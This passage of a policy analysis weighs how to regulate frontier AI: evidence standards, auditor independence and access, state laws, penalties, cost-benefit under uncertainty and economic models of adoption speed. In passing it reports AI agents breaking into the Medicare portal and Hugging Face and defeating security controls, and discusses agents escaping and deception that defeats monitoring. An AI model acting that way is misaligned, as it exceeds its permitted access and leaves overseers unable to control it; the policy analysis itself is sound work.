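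In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but this time it said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A law whose only test was whether the risk was low would have missed this possible crossing.

Reviewers should therefore judge separately whether the developer's evidence meets the standard and how likely they think the danger is, given everything they know. If the evidence falls short but the danger seems small, the law could allow a provisional release. The developer would keep the model on its own servers, monitor its use and supply the missing evidence by a fixed date. Being able to withdraw the model reduces the likely loss, so weaker evidence can be enough for a limited time.

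Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that formal standards of proof can yet be applied to the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it.

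The objection is much weaker for misuse, where evaluators can count successful attacks and compare groups of people. A legislature can already set numerical standards for misuse. For loss of control, it could require developers to publish their evidence and explain what would change their conclusion, and it could limit use more tightly while the methods remain weak. No known test could provide 95% confidence that a highly capable agent will never try to escape, so requiring it would currently amount to a ban.

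## Deciding who produces and checks the evidence

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic agreed. A law can require such reviews, but its drafters have to decide who picks the evaluator, who pays and what the evaluator may see.

### Four possible arrangements

| Who checks | Expertise | Access | Independence | Capacity | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Best on its own models | Complete | None | Large | Secrets stay inside | Lowest |
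| An evaluator the developer pays | High in a few specialities | Whatever the contract allows | Weak, since the client can leave | Small | Depends on a contract | Fees |
| An evaluator others appoint or pay | The same | Whatever the law requires | Stronger | The same small pool | Depends on law and contract | Fees, plus running the scheme |
| A government body | Strong on weapons, uneven elsewhere | Voluntary, unless the law compels it | Free of the companies, but not of politics | Limited by budgets and hiring | Can use classified information | Public money or a levy |

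Developers produce some of the best evidence, including the tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But the testers work for a company that loses money when a model fails their tests. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. The US regulator let Boeing certify much of its own work on the aircraft, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

A developer that pays an outside evaluator brings in new skills, but the evaluator is under pressure to be lenient because the developer can hire someone more agreeable next year. If a regulator appoints the same evaluator, the expertise is unchanged and most of that pressure disappears, but the regulator has to be able to tell good evaluators from bad ones.

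Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can recruit enough specialists or keep up with the technology. They want private firms to do most audits under public supervision, as in financial auditing, partly so that no single institution gains too much power over AI. Their concern about concentrated power is reasonable, given the restrictions that US officials imposed in June 2026 under unpublished criteria. However, many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have a stake in a private market for audits. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before release, which suggests that a government can build the expertise.

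### What an auditor has to see

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
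| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and test logs, computing records, unredacted safety cases and staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years | All models in full, training data, safety-related messages and any employee | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
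| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor can conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. Confirming that the developer reported its own tests accurately requires level 2, where the auditor repeats a sample of them. Ruling out a large undisclosed training run requires level 3, where the auditor has continuous records of the company's computing. Level 4 is meant to support such a conclusion even if a company or state is trying hard to cheat, as arms control inspections do.

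An accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about its developer. The developer may run a riskier model internally, or add a tool the day after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a well-protected public service may run on weights that are easy to steal. An audit of OpenAI's public models, for example, would not have covered the internal agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

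The half-month delay assumed for the example duty leaves time only for level 1. To reach level 2, evaluators would have to study the company between releases and use the final two weeks to test the new model. The assumed $25 million a year would pay for level 3, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and governments invested soon. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

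### What outside testers get now

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, used company documents and survey answers to compare outside testing at eight developers. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not mention any outside testing of the models the institute examined. The table covers the other five developers.

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest access | Publication |
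|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | A version without safety training or filters | Company approves findings from before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | The normal model with filters off | Company staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | A version without safety training or filters | Allowed after company review |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | An early version | Allowed after company review |
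| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | A version without safety training or filters | Allowed after release, without approval |

OpenAI's longest access period was shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code treats as appropriate for most risks. The code also lists a model's internal activations as an example of what evaluators may need, and none of the five reported sharing those. OpenAI's outside tests finished after the model was already in broad use inside the company. Generous access can be hard to verify. xAI reported the longest period but did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them how they used the access.

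Conditions seem to have worsened since then. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Axios did not say how many testers reported this, so it is unclear how common the problem is. Testers may also be reluctant to complain. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that because developers grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

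Giving evaluators less time with a model weakens the evidence they can produce. Suppose each run of a task takes eight hours and the connection allows ten runs at once, so an evaluator completes 30 runs a day. By the rule of three, ten days without a failure (300 runs) would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1%, while three days (90 runs) would put it at 3.3%. A law can prevent this by guaranteeing evaluators a minimum number of days and a minimum volume of use.

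### California, Illinois and evaluators inside companies

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill as it stood in July would have a state commission write two standards. These and other auditors would use one to test whether a system complies with state law and the other whether it substantially exceeds the legal minimum.

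The scheme is voluntary. A developer sued over AI harm can cite its audit, which is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The criteria for approving auditors are due by 1 May 2027. The other law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029, but does not require developers to hire them.

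The prospect of a better defence in court gives developers a reason to volunteer, but mainly those that expect to pass, so SB 813 will probably do little about the least careful companies. It may be more useful for building a profession that a later mandate could use. Four business groups that opposed AB 1405 called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", without agreed procedures or rules of conduct. This is a good reason not to require full audits immediately, but also a reason to pass laws that set such rules.

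Illinois requires an annual audit. The auditor must explain any material departure from the law, describe the audit's methods, disclose conflicts of interest and sign the result. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these hardly exist for frontier AI, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what an audit involves. The stricter draft Great American AI Act would require a federally licensed verifier to assess twice a year whether each large developer's safety framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it.

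California may soon move beyond its voluntary scheme. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), issued the same month, Newsom cited AI agents that defeated security controls and apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons. He told officials to speed up the new auditing laws and recommend stronger ones. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

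According to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 and SB 27, the bills introduced in December, implement these recommendations and in places go further.

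AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). That threshold would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, which is exempt from SB 53's heavier duties.

An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training and internal use, when the breaches of 2026 happened. The developer also cannot replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier firm. But an evaluator who spends years with the same engineers may start to share their assumptions, and spies may target evaluators. The state could reduce both risks by rotating evaluators every year or two and limiting what each can copy or remove.

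### Using federally funded research centres

A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* proposes that federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do the testing under the federal framework. These centres are non-profit bodies that do research for the government and already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. At present, the National Security Agency helps to set the classified benchmarks for hacking ability and also decides which models meet them.

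A developer would volunteer a model, and the Defense Department would assign it to a centre. The centre would test the model in an isolated environment and report a result for each threshold: exceeded, not exceeded, or "undetermined". The NSA's director would still make the final decision. The memo's suggested budget is $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million for each later year. At 24 models a year, the later budget would come to about $0.8–2.1 million per model.

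The centres would be independent of developers because their contracts restrict outside work, but they would be less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay them, so a centre might hesitate to contradict the NSA. Publishing how often the director overrules the centres would help show whether their findings affect decisions. The proposal covers only hacking ability, and only developers that volunteer. It would work best as a supplement to the example duty, for tests that need classified information.

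### How checking fails

#### Auditors who compete to be lenient

When developers choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor can lose business. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. That dependence is hard to avoid in frontier AI because there are so few developers to audit. If four audit firms shared the eight developers equally, each developer would provide half of a firm's income from audits required by the duty.

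Pollution audits provide unusually good evidence on how to prevent this. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people re-check some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors picked and paid by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

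The example duty could copy all of this, with a levy on developers funding the central pool. Anthropic has itself proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators. Re-checking is harder for AI than for smoke, but a regulator could give evaluators a model with deliberately planted faults and count how many they find. The share found would also help replace the 30% detection rate assumed in the earlier benefit calculation.

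It is a sign of leniency when developers change auditors after a critical report, or when an audit firm has never failed anyone. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, so some people in the profession also want stricter rules.

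#### Too few qualified people

The high-case cost estimate assumed 30 outside evaluators for each of the eight developers, or 240 in total. These evaluators would need rare skills that developers also want and can pay more for. People already move quickly between outside organizations and developers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study of SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and an adviser OpenAI.

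Cooling-off periods protect evaluators' independence but can worsen the shortage of evaluators. If a tenth of them leave for developers each year, a one-year ban on such moves would slow the loss but might also discourage people from becoming evaluators. Higher pay, funded by the levy, would do more to ease the shortage.

Test materials can also be scarce. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, while competing with the Russian and North Korean governments for them.

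A regulator can spot a shortage of qualified evaluators from long waiting lists, missed deadlines and the same few names on every report. Another sign would be frequent use of an exception in the EU's code for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

#### Checking paperwork instead of risk

Auditors can easily check whether a company held a meeting or signed a form, but it is much harder to tell whether its monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. An auditor short of time will therefore tend to concentrate on the forms. This risk is especially high for Illinois's audit, which requires no testing of models.

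The clearest sign that auditors are checking the wrong things is a run of reports whose findings all concern missing records. A regulator should ask how often an audit has led a developer to change a model, a safeguard or a release date. If none has after several years and dozens of releases, either the developers are remarkably careful or the auditors are checking the wrong things.

#### Disclosure that discourages candour

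Engineers will write less about risks if anything they write may appear in public or in a lawsuit. SB 53 addresses part of this problem. According to the California Legislature's digest, the act exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law.

Too much secrecy can make a company's safeguards harder for outsiders to judge. METR's reviewers changed their view of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the public had not seen. One compromise is to give the regulator the full report at once and the public a summary, then publish the rest after a fixed period, except for details that would help an attacker. Signs that a company has stopped being candid include vaguer reports, heavier editing by lawyers and a sudden fall in reported near misses while the number of agents grows.

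### Penalties, incident reports and whistleblowers

A company that considers only money will obey a duty if the expected loss from breaking it exceeds the gain:

p × (F + R) > G

Here p is the chance of getting caught, F is the fine, R is any other loss, such as cancelled contracts, and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer skips an evaluation and releases its model half a month early. If customers value each model's improvement at $250 million a month, as assumed in the earlier estimates, and the developer collects a fifth of that, it gains $25 million from the early release. It also saves about $8 million on the evaluation, for a total of about $33 million. The missing evaluation is public, so p is close to 1 and a fine of just over $33 million is enough to deter it. The maximum fine for a first violation in all three state laws is $1 million, which is far too low unless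 the developer expects to lose more than $32 million in business as well.

Cheating inside an evaluation is harder to deter. A developer might gain $50 million by hiding a fault that would take a month to fix. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine has to exceed $500 million to deter this. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $2 billion for a developer with $68 billion in annual revenue, which is more than enough. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a developer that expects a tenth of it, about $200 million, would still profit from cheating.

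Smaller companies can pay only so much in fines. Instead of raising fines further, a regulator can reduce the gain from hiding a fault, for example by suspending an unevaluated model until the evaluators have finished. It can also raise the chance of discovery. If that chance rose from 10% to 40%, the fine needed to deter a company from hiding the fault would fall from $500 million to $125 million.

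Incident reports make discovery more likely only if the law covers the right incidents. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, AB 1 would extend SB 53's narrow reporting duty to losses of control like the Hugging Face breach and shorten the deadline to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. A report written in an hour will contain mistakes, so companies need to be able to correct it without penalty.

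The penalty for hiding an incident should also be much larger than the cost of reporting it. If a report costs a company $5 million in bad publicity and follow-up work, and outsiders would discover an unreported incident 20% of the time, the fine for concealment has to exceed $25 million.

Whistleblowers matter most for violations that leave no public trace. If 50 employees know about a hidden fault and each independently has a 0.2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. Legal protection that doubled each person's chance would raise the total to about 18%. If 500 employees knew, the total would be 63% even without the extra protection. Hiding a fault is therefore risky for a company when many employees know about it, so the main concern is faults known to only a few.

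According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who report certain risks or violations. Outside evaluators may see the same evidence, but they are not the developer's employees and often work under a confidentiality agreement with it. A law that relies on outside evaluators should also protect them and void any contract term that stops them from warning the regulator.

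## Weighing the duty when probabilities are unknown

The example duty has an assumed cost of $2.2 billion a year, $200 million for compliance and $2 billion for late releases. To break even against a $1 trillion catastrophe, it has to lower the yearly probability of that catastrophe by 0.22 percentage points, but the earlier step-by-step estimate put the reduction at only 0.05 points. On these assumptions, the duty costs society $1.7 billion a year more than it saves.

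### Which assumptions change the verdict

Each row of the table changes one assumption and holds the others fixed. All amounts are illustrative and in millions of dollars a year.

| Change | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,200 | 504 | −1,696 |
| Compliance costs each developer $2.7 million instead of $25 million | 2,022 | 504 | −1,518 |
| Evaluators find every danger the developer missed, instead of 30% | 2,200 | 1,680 | −520 |
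| Each model's improvement is worth $50 million a month instead of $250 million | 600 | 504 | −96 |
| Each delayed release waits two days instead of half a month | 467 | 504 | +37 |
| The yearly chance of catastrophe is 3% instead of 0.5% | 2,200 | 3,024 | +824 |
| The catastrophe would cost $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion | 2,200 | 5,040 | +2,840 |

Compliance costs barely affect the result. Even with perfect evaluators, the duty would cost more than it returns, because developers would still ignore some findings and some fixes would still fail. Changing the baseline does not reverse the result either. If six of the eight developers would buy an evaluation anyway, and the other two account for half of the risk that testing could remove, the cost falls to $550 million and the benefit to $252 million.

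Whether the duty is justified depends on how long a wait legislators impose and on the chance of the catastrophe, which nobody can measure. With a half-month wait, the duty breaks even when that chance is 2.2% a year, or about 20% over a decade. With a two-day wait, it breaks even at 0.46% a year, or about 4.5% over a decade. Many people who reject the half-month wait could therefore support the two-day wait.

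### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Suppose officials agree only that the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe lies between 0.1% and 3%. They are choosing between no duty, the example duty, and a stricter duty that holds all 24 releases for two months. The example duty removes about a tenth of the risk. The stricter duty is assumed to remove half, at a cost of $12 billion in delay and $200 million in testing. The table gives the expected yearly cost of each option, including losses from catastrophes, in billions of dollars.

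| Option | If the chance is 0.1% | If the chance is 3% | Average | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 1.0 | 30.0 | 15.5 | 2.8 |
| Example duty | 3.1 | 29.2 | 16.2 | 2.1 |
| Two-month hold | 12.7 | 27.2 | 20.0 | 11.7 |

Under the **expected value** rule, officials weight each case by how likely they think it is and choose the option with the lowest average cost. With equal weights, they choose no duty. The example duty is the best option only if they put between 72% and 83% of the weight on the dangerous case. The rule's weakness is that equal weights are also a guess.

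Under the **best-worst-case rule**, officials compare the options in the most dangerous case and choose the cheapest, which is the two-month hold. They need no weights, but the answer depends heavily on the highest probability they consider. If they lower it from 3% to 2%, the rule favours having no duty. They also have to compare probabilities of catastrophe rather than final outcomes, because a catastrophe could happen under any option and the worst outcome with a duty is therefore always the catastrophe plus the cost of the duty.

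The least-regret rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost in the same case. Here the rule selects the example duty. The rule suits officials who expect criticism whichever way they err. Oddly, if officials dropped the two-month hold from the list because it was politically impossible, the maximum regret of having no duty would fall to $0.8 billion, and the rule would favor having no duty.

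Three reasonable rules therefore lead to three different choices, but a better-designed duty narrows the disagreement. If evaluators could start early enough to cut the wait to two days without doing worse work, the example duty would cost $1.4 billion in the safer case and $27.5 billion in the more dangerous one. It would have the lowest average cost of any option, at $14.4 billion, and the lowest maximum regret, at $0.4 billion. Its worst case would be within 1% of the two-month hold's.

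#### Keeping options open

When a decision cannot be undone, waiting for more information can be the better choice even if going ahead looks worthwhile. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to change course later.

Publishing a model's weights is such a decision. Suppose it would bring $6 billion in benefits but carry a 4% chance of a $100 billion disaster. Publishing now would then have an expected value of $2 billion. The developer could instead run the model on its own servers for six months, which would cut the benefit to $5 billion but reveal three-quarters of the dangers in time to keep the weights private. If the developer can stop the hosted model before it does serious harm, waiting has an expected value of about $3.9 billion, nearly $2 billion more than publishing now.

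Option value therefore matters most for open-weight models. Under the example duty, only the developer can choose to withhold the weights, and it loses that option if it publishes them despite a bad result. A legislature that relies on this argument should let someone other than the developer stop the release.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting under scientific uncertainty, but people use the name for different rules. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes examples of a weak and a strong version.

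- The weak version rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to postpone cost-effective measures.
- The strong version also puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. A meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, Wisconsin, endorsed it in 1998. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* adds that this version is not limited to serious or irreversible damage.

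The weak version permits the example duty if it is cost-effective, so officials still have to do the calculation above. The strong version would require something closer to the MONITOR Act's licence.

#### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulating and not regulating can both cause harm, and anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid both. For example, an evaluation might stop a model from helping a terrorist but also delay software that would have helped doctors diagnose cancer. If 100 people died because of the delay, the duty would itself threaten health, and under the principle its supporters would have to prove it safe.

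Sunstein argues that so many people find the principle useful because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and often ignore how likely a danger is. The breach at Hugging Face, for instance, is much easier to picture than a treatment that researchers would have found two weeks earlier. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) adds that precaution can distort regulators' priorities, justify protectionism and stifle innovation. It argues instead for rules on particular uses of language models, though such rules would do little about an agent that escapes inside its developer's own network.

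Sunstein does not oppose spending money to prevent unlikely disasters, and compares sensible precaution to insurance. His later article, *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), recommends balancing costs against benefits. That works well for familiar risks, but in the example here, people who weigh the costs and benefits disagree because they start from different probabilities.

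#### Replies to the objection

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues that Sunstein attacks an extreme version of the principle that nobody needs to adopt. He says the strong principle creates a presumption in favour of regulating a serious threat, which a company can overcome with evidence. The law could let the company do so by proving that its product's benefits exceed its costs. American drug approval already works in much this way and has not paralysed medicine.

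Sachs contrasts this with the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood in 2011. Under that act, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it, and manufacturers had no general duty to assess their chemicals. As a result, nobody had basic toxicity data for most of the chemicals in household products. The comparison suits language models, since developers also hold most of the evidence about their own products. Sachs's reply to the charge of paralysis is convincing, but it still requires someone to decide how much benefit justifies how much risk.

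Another reply limits the principle to disasters from which a society could not recover. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) illustrates this limit with a pedestrian who crosses a road at the wrong moment. The pedestrian may die, but the mistake does not spread to everyone else, and others may learn from it, so the principle does not apply. This answers the objection that precaution would stop people from crossing roads, but it does not support the example duty as calculated here, because a loss of $1 trillion, about 3% of a year's US GDP, would be terrible but recoverable. The principle would still cover a pandemic that ends civilisation or a permanent loss of control over AI, though officials would have to judge whether those dangers are credible.

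Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They accept that lawyers dispute the principle's exact content. Even if they are right, a government would have to act but would still need to decide whether to require audits, licences or a pause.

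### Building capacity now and regulating later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate before deciding whether strict regulation is necessary. They reason that AI might transform society within about ten years, that nobody knows how best to govern it, and that capable institutions take a long time to build. A government that waits for certainty may have no experts, information or legal power to act.

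The proposed measures include reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, information sharing between allied governments, voluntary security standards for model weights, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Governments would also be able to test models before release. Proponents expect the measures to have a negligible effect on companies' costs and on innovation, with taxpayers paying for most of them.

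Preparation is attractive under all of the decision rules above because it is cheap. If it cost $100 million a year, it would break even by lowering the yearly probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. It also creates option value, because officials with good information can tighten or relax the rules later.

But preparation helps only if someone acts in time. California's SB 53 took effect about 15 months after the governor vetoed SB 1047, and developers replace their models every few months. An expert agency that had to wait for a new statute could therefore act several model generations too late. Winter and Bullock's flexible powers would help, but would also let officials act on weak evidence. Their list also includes mandatory testing, which can delay releases, so the claim of negligible burden is doubtful for that measure.

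### Why economic models disagree about speed

Formal models can show when waiting is worthwhile. Their conclusions differ mainly because of different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is dangerous and whether they can stop using it.

#### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology might turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that had adopted it would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster is slightly reassuring. If μ is the probability that the technology is disastrous, μ₀ is its starting value, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive, then after t years

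μ / (1 − μ) = [μ₀ / (1 − μ₀)] × e^(−λt)

The numerical example starts with a 20% probability (μ₀) that the new technology can cause a disaster and assumes that, if it can, disasters occur at a rate of 0.05 a year (λ). After 20 years without a disaster, that probability falls to 8.4%, and after 40 years to 3.3%. The best policy is to let the least dangerous industries adopt the technology first and the others follow as confidence in its safety grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year.

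If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A more capable technology spreads more slowly because, in this model, it also does more damage, and because waiting gives up relatively less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

These results depend on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, made mostly for simplicity, that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They also say that the true values of the inputs are hugely uncertain. The useful part for a legislature is their "regulatory sandbox" policy, which bans the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date and allows it elsewhere, though the dates in their example are not a timetable for language models.

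#### Learning by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only by using the technology, and sooner if they use it more. Suppose that in each of two periods, full use brings a benefit of 1 but does damage of 4 if the technology is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, using the technology makes sense only if the chance of harm is below 25%.

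With a 30% chance of harm, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2. But that period also shows whether the technology is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it is safe and brings a further benefit worth 0.9, so the second period is worth 0.63 and the total is 0.43. Early use is worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm. (The manuscript's formula for this limit has a sign error, so the 39% comes from its payoffs.)

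Gans also compares this with learning in a laboratory and with technologies that people cannot give up. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best amount of early use. Optimists are those who expect the benefits to exceed the harm.

| Source of learning | People can stop using it | People cannot stop using it |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | More early use | Less for optimists, more for some pessimists |
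| Laboratory tests or time | No change | Less for optimists, no change for pessimists |

This argument supports short delays and gradual releases for closed language models. When agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, they exposed faults that earlier tests had not prevented, and their developer could change or withdraw the agents. The argument is much weaker for engineered pandemics, because the evidence from real use could be the catastrophe itself. Gans mainly has job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks in mind.

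#### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides how fast to expand a technology and cannot reverse the expansion. People learn both by using the technology and by waiting. The company knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator does, and it is more willing to take risks than society is because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

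Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, under these assumptions, an adaptive speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result regardless of what the company knows or how much it likes risk. The limit caps how far the technology may expand in each period, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might let a developer offer a new agent to 1% of its customers in the first month and 10% in the second, then remove the cap if monitoring finds nothing serious.

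A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows must have a reason to wait, such as private information that it expects to become clearer. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, society also gains from its caution, and the regulator has no need to push it to go faster. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the cap later. Otherwise, a company might expand quickly in the hope that officials would give in.

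The guarantee depends on how well informed the regulator is, because the regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose itself. A badly informed regulator could set the cap far too high or too low. The example duty is not an adaptive limit, because every major model gets the same test regardless of what evaluators found in earlier models. Legislators could make it adaptive by requiring longer tests after bad results and shorter tests after good ones.

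### A monthly risk cap with a deadline

Some proposals would slow development itself. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests four measures:

- a temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%;
- a rule that companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier;
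- a cap on risk, under which each company may cause no more than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month.

The group considers the risk cap the best option if the government can run it well. Several outside assessors, with as much access as employees, would estimate each company's risk for a coming period. The government would average their estimates and could adjust the cap as new evidence came in. A company could then choose the cheapest way to stay below the cap, such as better monitoring or a safer but less efficient design, instead of slowing down.

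A limit of 1% a month on each company's risk of causing a catastrophe is very high. If three companies stayed at that limit for a year, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 30%. The group contrasts this with the US aviation regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion per flight hour. But it doubts that even 1% would be easy to achieve once AI systems are rapidly improving AI. It also acknowledges that companies would put pressure on the assessors and that a hostile government could use the subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power are cruder but easier to check.

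#### Gan's calculation

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government can promise both to keep monthly risk below a cap and to finish within a deadline, so that a rival country does not overtake. Gan calculates the monthly rate of catastrophe as

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of running the current model, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, v is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger. Slower progress lowers the danger from each month's steps but prolongs the time spent running a dangerous model, so it helps only if people use the extra time to learn about safety.

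Gan's scenario caps the danger from each of three companies at about 1.6% a month. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, and the deadline allows 12 more. Without safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

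Gan then constructs a policy that can keep them if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. For a year, developers use all their computing power for safety research, then follow the development path they would have taken at full speed, a year late. Because computing power quadruples during that year, development takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest continues to go to safety research.

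At 69% productivity, the policy lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. They lose all of that value in the first two years, because they get no service until month 30. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, a gentler version would also leave an 8% risk, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

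The low risk comes from the year of safety research and the work that continues afterwards, not from the cap. On its own, a cap at this level with a 30-month deadline guarantees only that the chance of catastrophe stays below 77%.

The main inputs are unmeasured judgments by the AI Futures Project. The group offered the 75% risk, the 18 months and the year of possible delay as examples, and stressed its uncertainty. It also guessed that its risk cap could lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan worked backwards from that guess to find how productive safety research would have to be, so the 8% partly reflects the group's optimism about that research. Gan's equations still help show what a government would need to know, above all how much a month of safety research would reduce the risk. If the research achieved nothing, one version of the group's minimum shares would raise the risk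 by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would spend longer running dangerous models.

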